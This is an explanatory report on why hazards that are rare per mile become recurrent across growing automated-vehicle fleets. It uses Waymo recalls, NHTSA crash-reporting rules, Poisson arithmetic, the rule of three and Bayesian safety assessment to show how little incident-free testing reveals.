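# How hazards that are rare per mile become recurrent across a fleet of automated vehicles

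## Automated vehicles, test sets and recalls: the background

Automated vehicles are cars, vans and trucks in which a computer does some or all of the driving. Developers test them over many miles before offering rides or selling the feature. They learn a lot about everyday situations this way, but very little about situations that come up once in several million miles, which a fleet that drives hundreds of millions of miles a year will run into regularly. In Phoenix on December 11, 2023, two driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart while a tow truck was pulling it backwards at an angle. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo described this kind of encounter as "exceptionally rare." The company may well have been right, but a situation that is rare for any one car can still recur across a fleet. The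 question is how often to expect it and how much of this anyone could have known beforehand.

### Who is meant to catch the error

The Society of Automotive Engineers publishes a scale of driving automation with six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (all of the driving, everywhere). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, uses the same scale. For this report, the boundary between Level 2 and Level 3 matters far more than most of the others.

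A Level 2 driver assistance system can steer and control speed at the same time, while a Level 1 system does one or the other. The human must still "remain fully and continuously engaged in the driving task" under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). Millions of vehicles already have a Level 2 system, according to the agency's web page on its crash data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

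NHTSA uses the term automated driving system, or ADS, for Level 3 and above, meaning hardware and software that together can do all of the driving for a sustained period. At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take the wheel when prompted. At Level 4, the people inside are passengers, and nobody has to be ready to drive as long as the vehicle stays within the conditions its developer designed it for. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4. NHTSA classifies a system by what it is intended to do once mature, so it also classes a prototype with a safety operator behind the wheel as an ADS, which matters for crash counts.

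If the software in a Level 2 car fails to register a stopped truck ahead, the driver is supposed to see the truck and brake. If she does, there is no crash, and quite possibly nobody records the error. A crash happens only if both the software and the driver fail. In a robotaxi with no driver, only another part of the system can catch the error, such as a second sensor or a separate emergency-braking routine. So a count of Level 2 crashes measures how the software and driver perform together, and it is risky to read it as a measure of the software alone.

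### How developers train and score a perception model

An automated vehicle's perception model takes in camera images, often together with laser and radar returns, and outputs a list of objects with their positions and movements. It learns to recognize objects such as cyclists from examples rather than from hand-written rules. Developers collect recordings from the road, and people or other software label what each recording contains. A training program then runs the model on the labeled examples, measures how far its output is from the labels, and adjusts the model's millions of internal numbers to reduce the average error slightly. It repeats this process many times.

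A model can score well on its training examples by memorizing them, so developers keep back some recordings, called the held-out test set, and score the trained model on those. Two video frames taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so if one is used for training and the other for testing, the score will be too high. Developers usually prevent this by putting all the frames from a given drive in the same set.

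The headline result is an average over the whole test set, so failures in rare situations barely affect it. Suppose a test set has 100,000 images, of which 20 show a chain hung across a driveway. A model that gets every chain wrong and 99 percent of the other images right will score 98.98 percent. If it handled chains as well as everything else, it would score 99 percent. Nobody would notice that gap, and training the same model again from a different random starting point could easily change the score by more. Training also works by reducing an average error. If chains are equally scarce in the training data, getting them right barely lowers that average.

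Developers can score chains separately, as they can any situation they have labeled, but this is of limited help. With 20 examples, each mistake changes the score for chains by five percentage points. If all 20 images come from two drives past the same parking lot, the set contains only one chain, photographed 20 times. A situation that nobody labeled, or that no recording car encountered, has no score.

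### A chain across a driveway

The chain, hanging between two posts at the entrance to a private lot, is a useful example for defining some terms. It is thin and sags, and a camera facing it mostly picks up the empty driveway behind it.

The *hazard* is the type of situation, here a chain across a driveway that the vehicle is about to enter. An *encounter* is one occasion on which a vehicle meets the hazard, whether or not it handles it safely. Under this definition, a robotaxi that turns in to collect a passenger and finds the chain up has had an encounter, but one that passes along the street with the chain in view of its cameras has not, because it had nothing to avoid. Analysts have to settle such borderline cases before counting encounters, because two analysts who settle them differently will get different rates from the same driving logs.

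An *incident* is one occasion on which the system behaved dangerously. Driving into the chain is an incident. So is heading for it at speed and stopping only because a safety operator hit the brake, though nothing got bent. (NHTSA uses the word more loosely, mostly for crashes.)

*Exposure* is the amount of driving over which incidents could have happened. It is usually measured in miles, though hours or encounters are sometimes better. The choice of unit matters quite a lot for chains. For example, a robotaxi that drives half its miles on freeways passes no driveways there, so a low rate of incidents per mile may be due more to the freeways than to the software.

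The *operating domain*, which NHTSA calls the "operational design domain," is the set of roads, places, weather and speeds in which a system may drive. A developer can change the domain without changing the code. Keeping its cars out of private lots removes most chains from the domain, and later opening service in a suburb full of chained-off lots puts them back. A clean record from the old domain is then rather weak evidence of how the system will perform in the new one.

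### Where the American evidence comes from

Under US federal law, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards, which do not yet cover how well an automated driving system must drive. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) describes minimum performance standards that NHTSA is developing but has not yet formally proposed. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants the requirements finished before President Trump's current term ends, according to Stillman's Bloomberg report, *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*. For now, NHTSA mostly addresses dangerous driving behavior after it occurs, and most public evidence on rare hazards is a by-product of that work.

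NHTSA collects crash reports under Standing General Order 2021-01, which it first issued in 2021. The third amendment, in force in late 2026, took effect on June 16, 2025, and runs for three years from its issue that April. In a May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA answered public comments on the order, decided to keep it in its current form, and mentioned a plan to write it into permanent regulation.

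The order applies only to the companies that NHTSA names in it, of which there were 106 at the time of that notice. They must report certain crashes in which the driver assistance system or ADS was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A company has five days from learning of a crash to report it if the crash led to a death, a trip to the hospital or an airbag deployment, or if a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was struck. For an ADS, the five-day rule also covers crashes after which a vehicle needs towing. Less severe ADS crashes go into a monthly report if the property damage probably exceeds $1,000, or with less damage if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or was the striking vehicle.

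These rules cover incidents involving the chain unevenly. If a robotaxi snaps the chain and scratches its bumper, the crash must be reported. The same crash in a Level 2 car must be reported only if an airbag deploys or someone is hospitalized. No report is required if the robotaxi brakes far too late but stops an inch short of the chain, since NHTSA declined to add near misses because of the extra burden on industry.

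NHTSA expects about 5,400 ADS crashes a year to qualify for reporting, against about 3,700 crash reports for Level 2. The difference is weak evidence of which is safer, partly because the reporting threshold is lower for ADS crashes. Private owners also drive most Level 2 cars, and many of those cars send little data to the manufacturer, which may never learn that the system was on. More importantly, NHTSA doesn't collect mileage under the order, and it cautions that the counts are not adjusted for miles driven or fleet size. In its 2026 notice, it refused requests to start collecting mileage because the order is meant to give early warning, not to rate performance. The agency can still ask a company for mileage during an investigation, but outsiders who want to calculate an incident rate have to find the mileage elsewhere.

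An investigation begins with screening, in which NHTSA analysts assess the severity of the hazard, its likelihood, and the number of vehicles affected, according to the agency's guide to the complaint process. No fixed number of reports triggers a case, according to an older version of NHTSA's website, so a couple of unusual collisions can be enough. Most cases start as a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA sends the manufacturer questions and studies the reply. The case then ends in a recall, closes, or moves up to an engineering analysis, a more detailed technical study, as described in a set of NHTSA slides. The agency aims to finish a preliminary evaluation within eight months and an engineering analysis within 18, according to its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. It also runs recall queries, which examine whether an earlier recall worked.

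Federal law requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA of every safety-related defect that involves an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury, according to an NHTSA report on its defects office. The notice is due within five working days after the company or the agency determines that the defect is safety-related. *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports*, Part 573 of the transport title of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets that deadline, so people in the field call the notice a Part 573 report.

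The form is short. Waymo's February 2024 filing takes four pages, with entries for the number of units, the estimated percentage with the defect, the defect itself, the safety risk, a dated chronology and the remedy. The chronology is the most valuable part for studying rare hazards, because the company has to describe what happened and what it did between the first incident and the filing. The form has no entry for miles driven, so a company can call a situation exceptionally rare without giving a figure, as Waymo did.

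### What a software recall is

In a software recall, the manufacturer gives formal notice that its software has a safety defect and remedies it with an update, which the vehicle can often download over a wireless connection without going back to a dealer. The recall covers every vehicle that runs the faulty version. In a recall for a bad batch of bolts, perhaps a few percent of the cars actually have the flaw, but a software defect is present in every recalled vehicle, which is why Waymo put the percentage with the defect at 100.

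*Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025), an NHTSA letter dated May 13, 2025, acknowledges Waymo's recall of 1,212 driving systems whose software could let a vehicle run into chains, gates and similar barriers. The defect affected software released before November 7, 2024, and Waymo had updated every affected vehicle by December 26 of that year, more than four months before the letter. The five-day deadline starts with the determination that a safety defect exists, which can come long after the first collision, so the date of a recall is a poor guide to when the collisions occurred.

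Software recalls rarely take cars off the road. Once a manufacturer has notified NHTSA of a safety defect in a vehicle, federal law forbids it to sell that vehicle or put it into interstate commerce until the defect is remedied, so the ban does not affect a company that updates its whole fleet before filing. In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo could assure riders that its service had continued without interruption. One exception came in 2026, when Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles after some had driven through construction zones at speed. Stillman reported that it also suspended its freeway service, in effect narrowing its operating domain.

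The size of a software recall also does not indicate how often the hazard led to an incident. The 1,212 units in the chain recall are the driving systems that had the old software. NHTSA's letter does not include how many chains they encountered or over how many miles.

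## Expected incidents: the rate per mile times the miles driven

A company that calls a situation exceptionally rare has supplied half of a forecast. The other half is how far its vehicles are going to drive. Multiplying the two gives the average number of incidents to foresee:

expected count = incident rate × miles

Suppose a robotaxi's software mishandles a chain across a driveway once every 10 million miles on average, a rate of 0.1 incidents per million miles. A developer that tests the software over one million miles should expect 0.1 incidents, which usually means none. A fleet that drives 200 million miles a year with the same software would average 20 incidents a year, because it drives 200 times the test mileage.

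The rate and the miles have to refer to the same kind of driving. If the test cars spent half their miles on freeways, where there are no driveways, the rate on city streets alone was 0.2 per million miles, and a fleet that drives all of its 200 million miles in the city should expect 40 incidents. A developer that knows the rate for each kind of road can multiply each rate by the miles the fleet drives on that kind of road and add the results.

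The figure of 20 a year also assumes that the software doesn't change during the year. If engineers find and fix the problem after three months, the fleet will have had about five incidents by then.

### From an average to a probability

Analysts usually use the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, to convert an expected count such as 0.1 into the chance that a test will have no incidents. Waymo uses the same distribution to put error bars on the crash rates it publishes.

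The idea is simple enough to work out by hand. Cut the million-mile test into a million pieces of one mile each. In each piece the chance of an incident is 1 in 10 million, so the chance of getting through it cleanly is 0.9999999. The chance of getting through all of them is that number multiplied by itself a million times, which comes to 0.905. Cutting the miles into ever smaller pieces leads to an exact formula, in which exp is the exponential function:

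P(no incidents) = exp(−rate × miles)

P(at least one incident) = 1 − exp(−rate × miles)

The expected number of incidents in the test is 0.1, so there is a 90 percent chance that the failure won't occur during the test. For the fleet, the expected number is 20 a year, and the chance of a year with no incidents is about one in 500 million.

The same reasoning gives the chance of any particular number of incidents. Writing μ for the expected count:

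P(exactly k incidents) = exp(−μ) × μᵏ ÷ k!

(The term k! is k × (k − 1) × … × 1.) With an expected count of 2, the chance of no incidents is 14 percent, the chances of one and of two are 27 percent each, and the chance of four or more is 14 percent. With an expected count of 20, the actual number will fall between 12 and 29 in about 19 years out of 20. So if a fleet has 26 incidents one year and 15 the next, the expected count may well not have changed.

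The average wait between incidents is one divided by the rate, or 10 million miles. A private motorist who drives 12,000 miles a year would take more than 800 years to cover that distance, and the fleet covers it in about 18 days. The fleet's waits vary widely. Half are shorter than 13 days, and about one in 20 is longer than 55 days. A month without an incident is therefore poor evidence that an update has worked, since about one 30-day stretch in five would have no incidents even if the update had changed nothing.

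These probabilities assume that the rate is constant, so every mile carries the same small risk no matter which car drives it or when. They also assume that incidents are independent, so one doesn't make another more or less likely. Neither assumption is strictly true of robotaxis. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), for instance, Waymo lists seven vehicles that entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18, 2026.

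Unlike the probabilities, the expected count doesn't depend on whether incidents are independent, because averages add either way. Suppose chain incidents always came in pairs, much as two taxis hit the same towed truck in Phoenix, with the average rate still at one per 10 million miles. The expected count for the fleet would still be 20 a year, in ten pairs. But the million-mile test would now find no incidents 95 percent of the time instead of 90, because there would be half as many separate occasions on which incidents occurred.

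### One passenger's risk and the fleet's total

The table below gives the expected number of incidents a year for three rates and four fleets, assuming each vehicle drives 50,000 miles a year. The percentages in brackets give the chance of at least one incident in the year. Where there is no percentage, the chance is above 99.9 percent.

| Average miles between incidents | 20 vehicles (1 million miles a year) | 400 vehicles (20 million) | 4,000 vehicles (200 million) | 40,000 vehicles (2 billion) |
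|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 (63%) | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 10 million | 0.1 (10%) | 2 (86%) | 20 | 200 |
| 100 million | 0.01 (1%) | 0.2 (18%) | 2 (86%) | 20 |

The number 20 appears three times along a diagonal because a developer that makes its software ten times safer and its fleet ten times larger has as many incidents as before. The bottom row is probably the most troublesome for a developer. With 400 vehicles, a failure that happens once in 100 million miles should happen about once in five years, and the engineers may never learn that it exists. With 40,000 vehicles, it should happen every two or three weeks.

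A larger fleet does not change a passenger's risk on a given trip. At one incident per 10 million miles, a five-mile ride carries a risk of 1 in 2 million, whether the company owns 20 cars or 40,000. Someone who takes 400 such rides a year runs a risk of 1 in 5,000 over the year. The fleet's expected total is the sum of these small risks. Driving 200 million miles is equivalent to 40 million five-mile rides, and 40 million times 1 in 2 million is 20 expected incidents.

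A passenger deciding whether to get into an automated vehicle should look at the rate of incidents per mile. The number of incidents in last month's news is almost irrelevant to her. A regulator also has to consider the total, because 20 collisions a year do the same damage however many uneventful rides took place between them.

People outside the car are in a different position from the passenger. A road worker doesn't choose how many robotaxis pass her, and if ten times as many come by, her risk from robotaxis is ten times as high. (Whether her total risk goes up depends on how dangerous the human drivers they replace would have been.)

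### How far the fleets drive

Waymo publishes by far the most usable mileage data of any American robotaxi company. It reports that its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver across five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. Comparing that total with Waymo's earlier figures, which ran to the end of 2025, shows how quickly the fleet is adding miles.

| Area | Driverless miles through December 2025 (millions) | Through June 2026 (millions) | Added in six months (millions) |
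|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 68.6 | 92.1 | 23.5 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 53.5 | 82.4 | 28.9 |
| Los Angeles | 37.9 | 67.1 | 29.2 |
| Austin | 10.7 | 21.1 | 10.3 |
| These four areas together | 170.7 | 262.7 | 92.0 |
| Atlanta | not included | 8.6 | – |

In half a year, Waymo's cumulative mileage grew by more than half in the four older areas and nearly doubled in Austin.

In a June post, Waymo (2026) reported a total of more than 220 million miles through March. That leaves at most about 51 million for April, May and June, or a little under 4 million a week. At that pace the fleet would drive about 200 million miles a year, so the worked example is close to Waymo's pace in the spring of 2026.

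The pace in late 2026 is probably higher. The published totals cover five areas, but Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports driverless rides in 15 that November. Waymo (2026) also reported 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple the 2024 total, and over 400,000 a week by February 2026. The company is aiming for a million a week by the end of 2026, according to Levin's *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*.

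February's rides and the miles driven that winter suggest about nine miles per ride, including the empty driving between passengers. If that ratio holds, a million rides a week means between 450 and 500 million miles a year. A failure that happens once in 10 million miles would happen nearly once a week.

The vehicle counts in Waymo's recalls show the same growth. Its February 2024 recall covered 444 vehicles, and later ones covered 672 in June 2024, 1,212 in May 2025, 3,067 in December 2025 and 3,871 in June 2026. These are counts of vehicles with the affected software, not of incidents.

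They are also an imperfect measure of fleet size. The 1,212 vehicles had software from before November 2024, so that figure describes the fleet of late 2024 better than that of the following May. The 3,871 are only the vehicles capable of driving on freeways without a human, and NHTSA's copy of the filing makes clear that Waymo had others. Still, going from 444 to 3,871 in 28 months amounts to doubling about every nine months. If each vehicle drove as far as before, a failure that came up once a year in the fleet of early 2024 would come up about every six weeks in the fleet of mid-2026. (Dividing 200 million miles a year by 3,871 vehicles gives about 52,000 miles each, which is where the table's round figure of 50,000 comes from.)

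When a fleet grows this fast, last year's incident count is a bad forecast for next year. If a hazard led to two incidents last year and the fleet will drive twice as many miles next year, the sensible forecast is four, unless the software or the places where the fleet drives have changed.

Exposure can also drop suddenly. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company also suspended freeway service in other states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. With no driverless freeway miles, the expected number of driverless freeway incidents is zero, regardless of how the software would have performed there.

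For most other fleets, the mileage is missing. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, studied crashes of automated vehicles from 2021 through 2024 and picked out those that a human driver would probably have reported to the police. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* lists 89 involving Waymo, 50 involving Cruise (General Motors' former robotaxi company), 10 involving Amazon's Zoox and 10 involving other companies. Only Waymo had volunteered its mileage, so IIHS could work out a meaningful rate for Waymo alone. IIHS's own summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), called for improvements to the federal monitoring system.

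Mileage figures are also missing for driver-assistance systems, including Tesla's. Their exposure could be much larger than any robotaxi fleet's because millions of cars have such a system. If one million owners each drove 5,000 miles a year with a Level 2 system engaged, they would cover 5 billion miles, about 25 times Waymo's annual pace in spring 2026. Software that makes a certain dangerous error once in 10 million miles would make it 500 times a year. The number of resulting crashes would depend on how often drivers step in.

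### Los Angeles: more crashes, fewer per mile

The expected number of incidents can rise while the rate per mile falls, if the miles driven grow by a larger factor than the rate shrinks. A company that halves its crash rate and drives four times as many miles should expect twice as many crashes.

Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 by early October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). But the newspaper also found that Waymo's crash rate had fallen from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. The crash counts came from a dashboard that Matthew Raifman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built from federal crash reports.

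It is believable that the count fell, but not by as much as the drop from 57 to six suggests. In June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring companies to report every crash with any property damage, however slight. Waymo (2025) pointed out in the release notes to its data that overall crash rates from before and after the change therefore can't be compared directly. Some of the drop comes from the new reporting rules, and the published totals don't show how much. The rule change also lowers the later counts, so the 2026 figure would have been higher than 186 under the old rules.

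Injury crashes are a better guide, because companies had to report them both before and after June 2025. Through December 2025, Waymo had 0.90 injury crashes per million miles in Los Angeles over 37.9 million miles, or 34 crashes. Through June 2026, the rate was 0.86 over 67.1 million miles, or 58 crashes. The difference is 24 injury crashes over 29.2 million miles in the first half of 2026, a rate of 0.82 per million miles.

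In six months, Waymo had 24 injury crashes in Los Angeles, compared with 34 in all its earlier driving there, while its crash rate fell slightly. A resident who followed only the counts would probably conclude that the cars were getting worse, but the clear change was in the number of miles driven. These numbers are also too small to show that the cars were getting better. With 24 crashes, the Poisson model gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.2 crashes per million miles for the underlying rate in those six months, and the earlier rate of 0.90 is well within that range.

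On its safety page, Waymo advises readers to look at rates rather than absolute counts, because a growing service will have more collisions even as its driving improves. Rates help show whether the software is getting better, but a fire chief who wants to know how many times robotaxis will get in the way of an engine next year needs a count. She can estimate it by multiplying the rate of these incidents per mile by next year's miles.

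Crash totals are also hard to use for studying rare hazards because a crash can happen without any mistake by the software. The Los Angeles Times found that the Waymo was stopped in 82 of the 186 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2026. In one of these, a truck hit a Waymo from behind as it waited at a light. Such crashes raise the total but are little help in judging how the software handles chains. The total also excludes near misses.

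The total can also hide a change in one hazard. At six crashes per million miles, a fleet driving 200 million miles a year would report 1,200 crashes. If its vehicles hit a chain once in 10 million miles, those collisions would account for 20 of the crashes, or less than 2 percent. If a software update then doubled the rate of collisions with chains but cut all other crashes by 5 percent, the total would fall to about 1,160. The company could truthfully report a lower crash rate even though collisions with chains had risen to 40.

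## What an incident-free test record says about rare hazards

A developer has to estimate how often its software mishandles a rare hazard, such as a chain across a driveway, from a test record that usually contains no such incidents. An analyst has to work out which rates could plausibly have produced that record.

### The rule of three

Under the Poisson model, the chance of driving T miles without an incident is exp(−rate × T). If the rate is high, a clean test takes a lot of luck. Analysts conventionally rule out luck that comes up less than 1 time in 20, so they look for the rate at which a clean test has a 5 percent chance:

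exp(−rate × T) = 0.05

rate × T = ln 20 ≈ 3

rate ≈ 3 ÷ T

The rule of three puts the 95 percent upper limit on the incident rate at three incidents per T miles after T miles without an incident.

Suppose a developer has driven 20 million test miles without a chain incident. The 95 percent upper limit on the incident rate is 3 in 20 million miles, or 0.15 per million, so a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year with the same software could have up to 30 incidents a year. Software that would cause 20 incidents a year in that fleet had a 14 percent chance of completing the test without one.

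Thirty is an upper limit rather than a forecast, and the true figure may be zero. The 95 percent means that software with a rate above the limit would have less than a 5 percent chance of completing the test without an incident. It is not the probability that this software's rate is below the limit. To calculate that probability, an analyst also needs some idea, formed without the test result, of how safe the software is.

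The fleet's annual limit is three times the ratio of its annual miles to the test miles. To bring it down to one incident a year, the developer needs 600 million incident-free test miles, which the entire fleet would take three years to drive. If the fleet doubles in size, the limit rises to 60 a year, even though the evidence about the software is unchanged.

One incident during the test raises the multiplier from 3 to 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. A no-incidents requirement can fail good software. If a regulator requires 20 million miles without an incident, software that averages one incident per 20 million miles, a third of the permitted rate, has a 63 percent chance of failing. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, design tests that permit a set number of failures, and weigh the chance that a bad system passes against the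 chance that a good one fails. Permitting failures makes good software more likely to pass, but the test then needs more miles to reject bad software reliably.

The rule also assumes that the test miles resemble the fleet's miles. If half of the 20 million test miles were on freeways, the limit for a fleet that stays in the city is 60 incidents a year instead of 30. In *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017) assume that testing covers the operating domain evenly and warn that favoring some scenarios can lead to wrong conclusions. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo show how to correct the limit when the mix of situations in the test differs from the mix in service, but the correction works only for situations that someone has thought to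 classify.

The upper limit that an incident-free test puts on the incident rate holds only if someone would have noticed every incident. If safety operators and log reviewers miss half of them, the limit doubles. It also doubles if incidents always come in pairs, because the test then limits the rate of pairs, each of which is two incidents. With every software update, it becomes less clear how many of the old miles still count.

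### RAND's 275 million miles

The best-known use of this arithmetic concerns deaths. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, asked how far automated vehicles would have to drive without a fatality to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. In 2013 the American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Their formula uses the confidence level C and the reliability R, which is the chance of getting through one mile without a failure:

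miles = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

For rare failures, the failure-free mileage needed to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a given value is almost exactly 3 divided by that value, which is known as the rule of three. For a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, this gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

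More frequent outcomes take far less driving to assess. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that automated cars match them. These distances are minimums because they assume that no deaths or injuries occur during the test. Once deaths occur, an analyst has to estimate their rate, and an estimate within 20 percent requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence on deaths and injuries.

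The limit also depends on the confidence level. They note that the automotive industry sometimes uses 50 percent for vehicle components. At that level the multiplier falls from 3 to 0.7, so the developer with 20 million incident-free miles could quote a limit of 7 chain incidents a year instead of 30 from the same record.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, almost exactly RAND's distance. Waymo would pass RAND's test only if none of those miles involved a death and the same software had driven all of them, but it has updated its software repeatedly. RAND's benchmark also covers every kind of American road and includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile. Excluding motorcyclists would lower the human death rate and increase the required distance.

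Even if a vehicle passed, that would be weak evidence about any one hazard. Suppose its software drives it into a chain once in 10 million miles, and one such collision in 100 kills somebody. Over 275 million miles the vehicle would hit about 27 chains, and there would be a 76 percent chance that none of those collisions was fatal.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, argues that RAND asked for too many test miles. He criticizes RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, to produce estimates in the billions of miles. Millions of miles are typically enough under his own "Vision Zero" criterion for fatal crashes, though Sweden, where fatal crashes are already very rare, would need 1.9 billion. His objection doesn't apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived from the binomial distribution. It also isn't clear how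 a few million miles could answer RAND's question. After 5 million miles without a death, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 60 deaths per 100 million miles, 55 times the human rate.

### Starting from a prior belief

Unlike the rule of three, Bayesian methods use what developers know about their software before it goes on the road. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But a test with no failures contains little information, so the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. An assessor who chooses a prior for its mathematical convenience may build in assumptions that she couldn't defend.

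*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference, which doesn't require the assessor to specify a full prior distribution. The assessor gives a safety goal, the probability that the vehicle already meets it, and a lower limit on the failure rate, because even perfect software can't prevent every burst tire. Many priors fit those statements, and the method uses the one that leads to the least confidence in the safety claim.

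For a clean test, this worst-case prior is easy to describe. If the vehicle meets the goal, it only just meets it. If it doesn't, its rate is barely above the limit that the assessor wants to establish, since a slightly bad vehicle is the hardest kind to expose by driving. The odds that the vehicle is a good one then grow with every clean mile:

odds after the test = odds before × exp((limit − goal) × miles)

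In their example, the goal is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and the test has to establish that the rate is no higher than the human one. An assessor who is 90 percent sure that the vehicle meets the goal starts with odds of 9 to 1. To be 95 percent sure that it is at least as safe as a human, she needs odds of 19 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double her odds. That takes 69 million fatality-free miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. An assessor who is only 10 percent sure starts at 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles. One who is 50 percent sure needs 273 million, nearly the same as RAND's figure, and one who is already 95 percent sure needs no road test.

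The saving comes entirely from the prior belief, so the 90 percent needs to be supported by evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing that evidence from simulation, the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, and above all a simple backup that does not rely on machine learning, such as a separate routine that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify such a routine by conventional methods, which they can't yet do for the learned software that handles most of the driving.

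If the belief is wrong, the shorter test is unlikely to expose the mistake. A vehicle as deadly as a human driver has a 5 percent chance of completing RAND's 275 million miles without a death, but a 47 percent chance of completing 69 million. A vehicle twice as deadly still has a 22 percent chance of completing the 69 million. If the evidence justified only 10 percent confidence at the start, 69 million miles without a death should have raised it to 19 percent, not 95.

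If there is a single death, the same 90 percent belief requires about 1.6 billion miles in total instead of 69 million. The requirement rises so much because the method always assumes the least favorable prior. In this case, that prior makes a good vehicle almost incapable of killing anyone, so the death is strong evidence that this vehicle isn't a good one.

An assessor cannot use incident-free miles, however many, to support a claim stricter than the original goal, because she never expressed a belief about anything stricter. The evidence also does not transfer easily to a new city. After 69 million incident-free miles in one city, an assessor who is 99 percent sure that a second city is no more dangerous needs another 19 million there. If she is only 80 percent sure, she needs 170 million, more than she needed in the first city, because she has no direct belief that the vehicle meets the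 goal in the second.

Zhao and colleagues show that a worst-case prior for one measure can be too optimistic for another. The prior described above puts the bad vehicles just over the limit, which is cautious for deciding whether the rate is below it. A forecaster estimating the expected number of deaths needs a different prior, one that also accounts for vehicles far over the limit.

A developer could base its belief about chains on a few hundred staged encounters in a parking lot, but it is much harder to see what could justify 90 percent confidence about a hazard nobody on the team has thought of.

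### The cost of learning from rare events

A clean record also gives engineers little to learn from. At one incident per 10 million miles, a 20-million-mile test produces two examples on average, and collecting a thousand would take 10 billion miles.

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the rarity of dangerous moments makes training noisier as well as leaving few examples to learn from. Suppose that only dangerous moments contain useful information about safety, and that the contributions of ordinary driving cancel out on average. The ordinary moments still add random noise to each adjustment the training program makes. If one example in a million is dangerous, and dangerous and ordinary examples are equally noisy, the variance of the adjustment is at least a million times what it would be if the program ignored the ordinary examples. Variance is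 inversely proportional to the number of examples, so the program would need about a million times as many to get the same precision.

As Liu and Feng say, the assumption of equal noise is most believable early in training, when the model's internal numbers are still close to random. Ordinary driving probably produces less noise in a model that already handles it well, so the factor of a million is better taken as an illustration than a measurement.

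One option is to train only on the dangerous moments, but someone has to find them. Crashes alone aren't enough, because the model also has to learn from near misses that the vehicle handled well. Even in a recording of a crash, most of the drive may have been uneventful.

Testing has the same problem, since most test miles contain nothing dangerous. Engineers can stage rare events in simulation, but Liu and Feng found that most existing methods could handle only short scenes with a few other road users. Koopman (2018) also points out in *Software Risk and Autonomy* that simulation and closed test tracks test only things that somebody has thought of.

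### When the rare hazards outnumber the common ones

So far we have considered only one hazard, the chain, but a fleet faces many. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, compares two imaginary worlds in which a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once in a million miles on average. The first has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The table shows what happens in each world during a billion-mile test, after which engineers fix every kind of surprise they have seen, and then in a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year.

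| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds seen at least once | 100 | about 1,000 |
| Share of kinds seen | nearly all | 1% |
| Miles between incidents after the repairs | billions | 1.01 million |
| Fleet incidents a year after the repairs | nearly 0 | 198 |

The overall incident rate before any repairs is the same whether there are 100 kinds of surprise or 100,000, so a developer could not tell the two cases apart from the rate alone. If there are 100, testing and repairing solves the problem. If there are 100,000, the engineers' thousand or so repairs only reduce the fleet's total from 200 incidents a year to 198. The fleet would meet each of these hazards about once in 500 years, but together they account for nearly all of the remaining risk.

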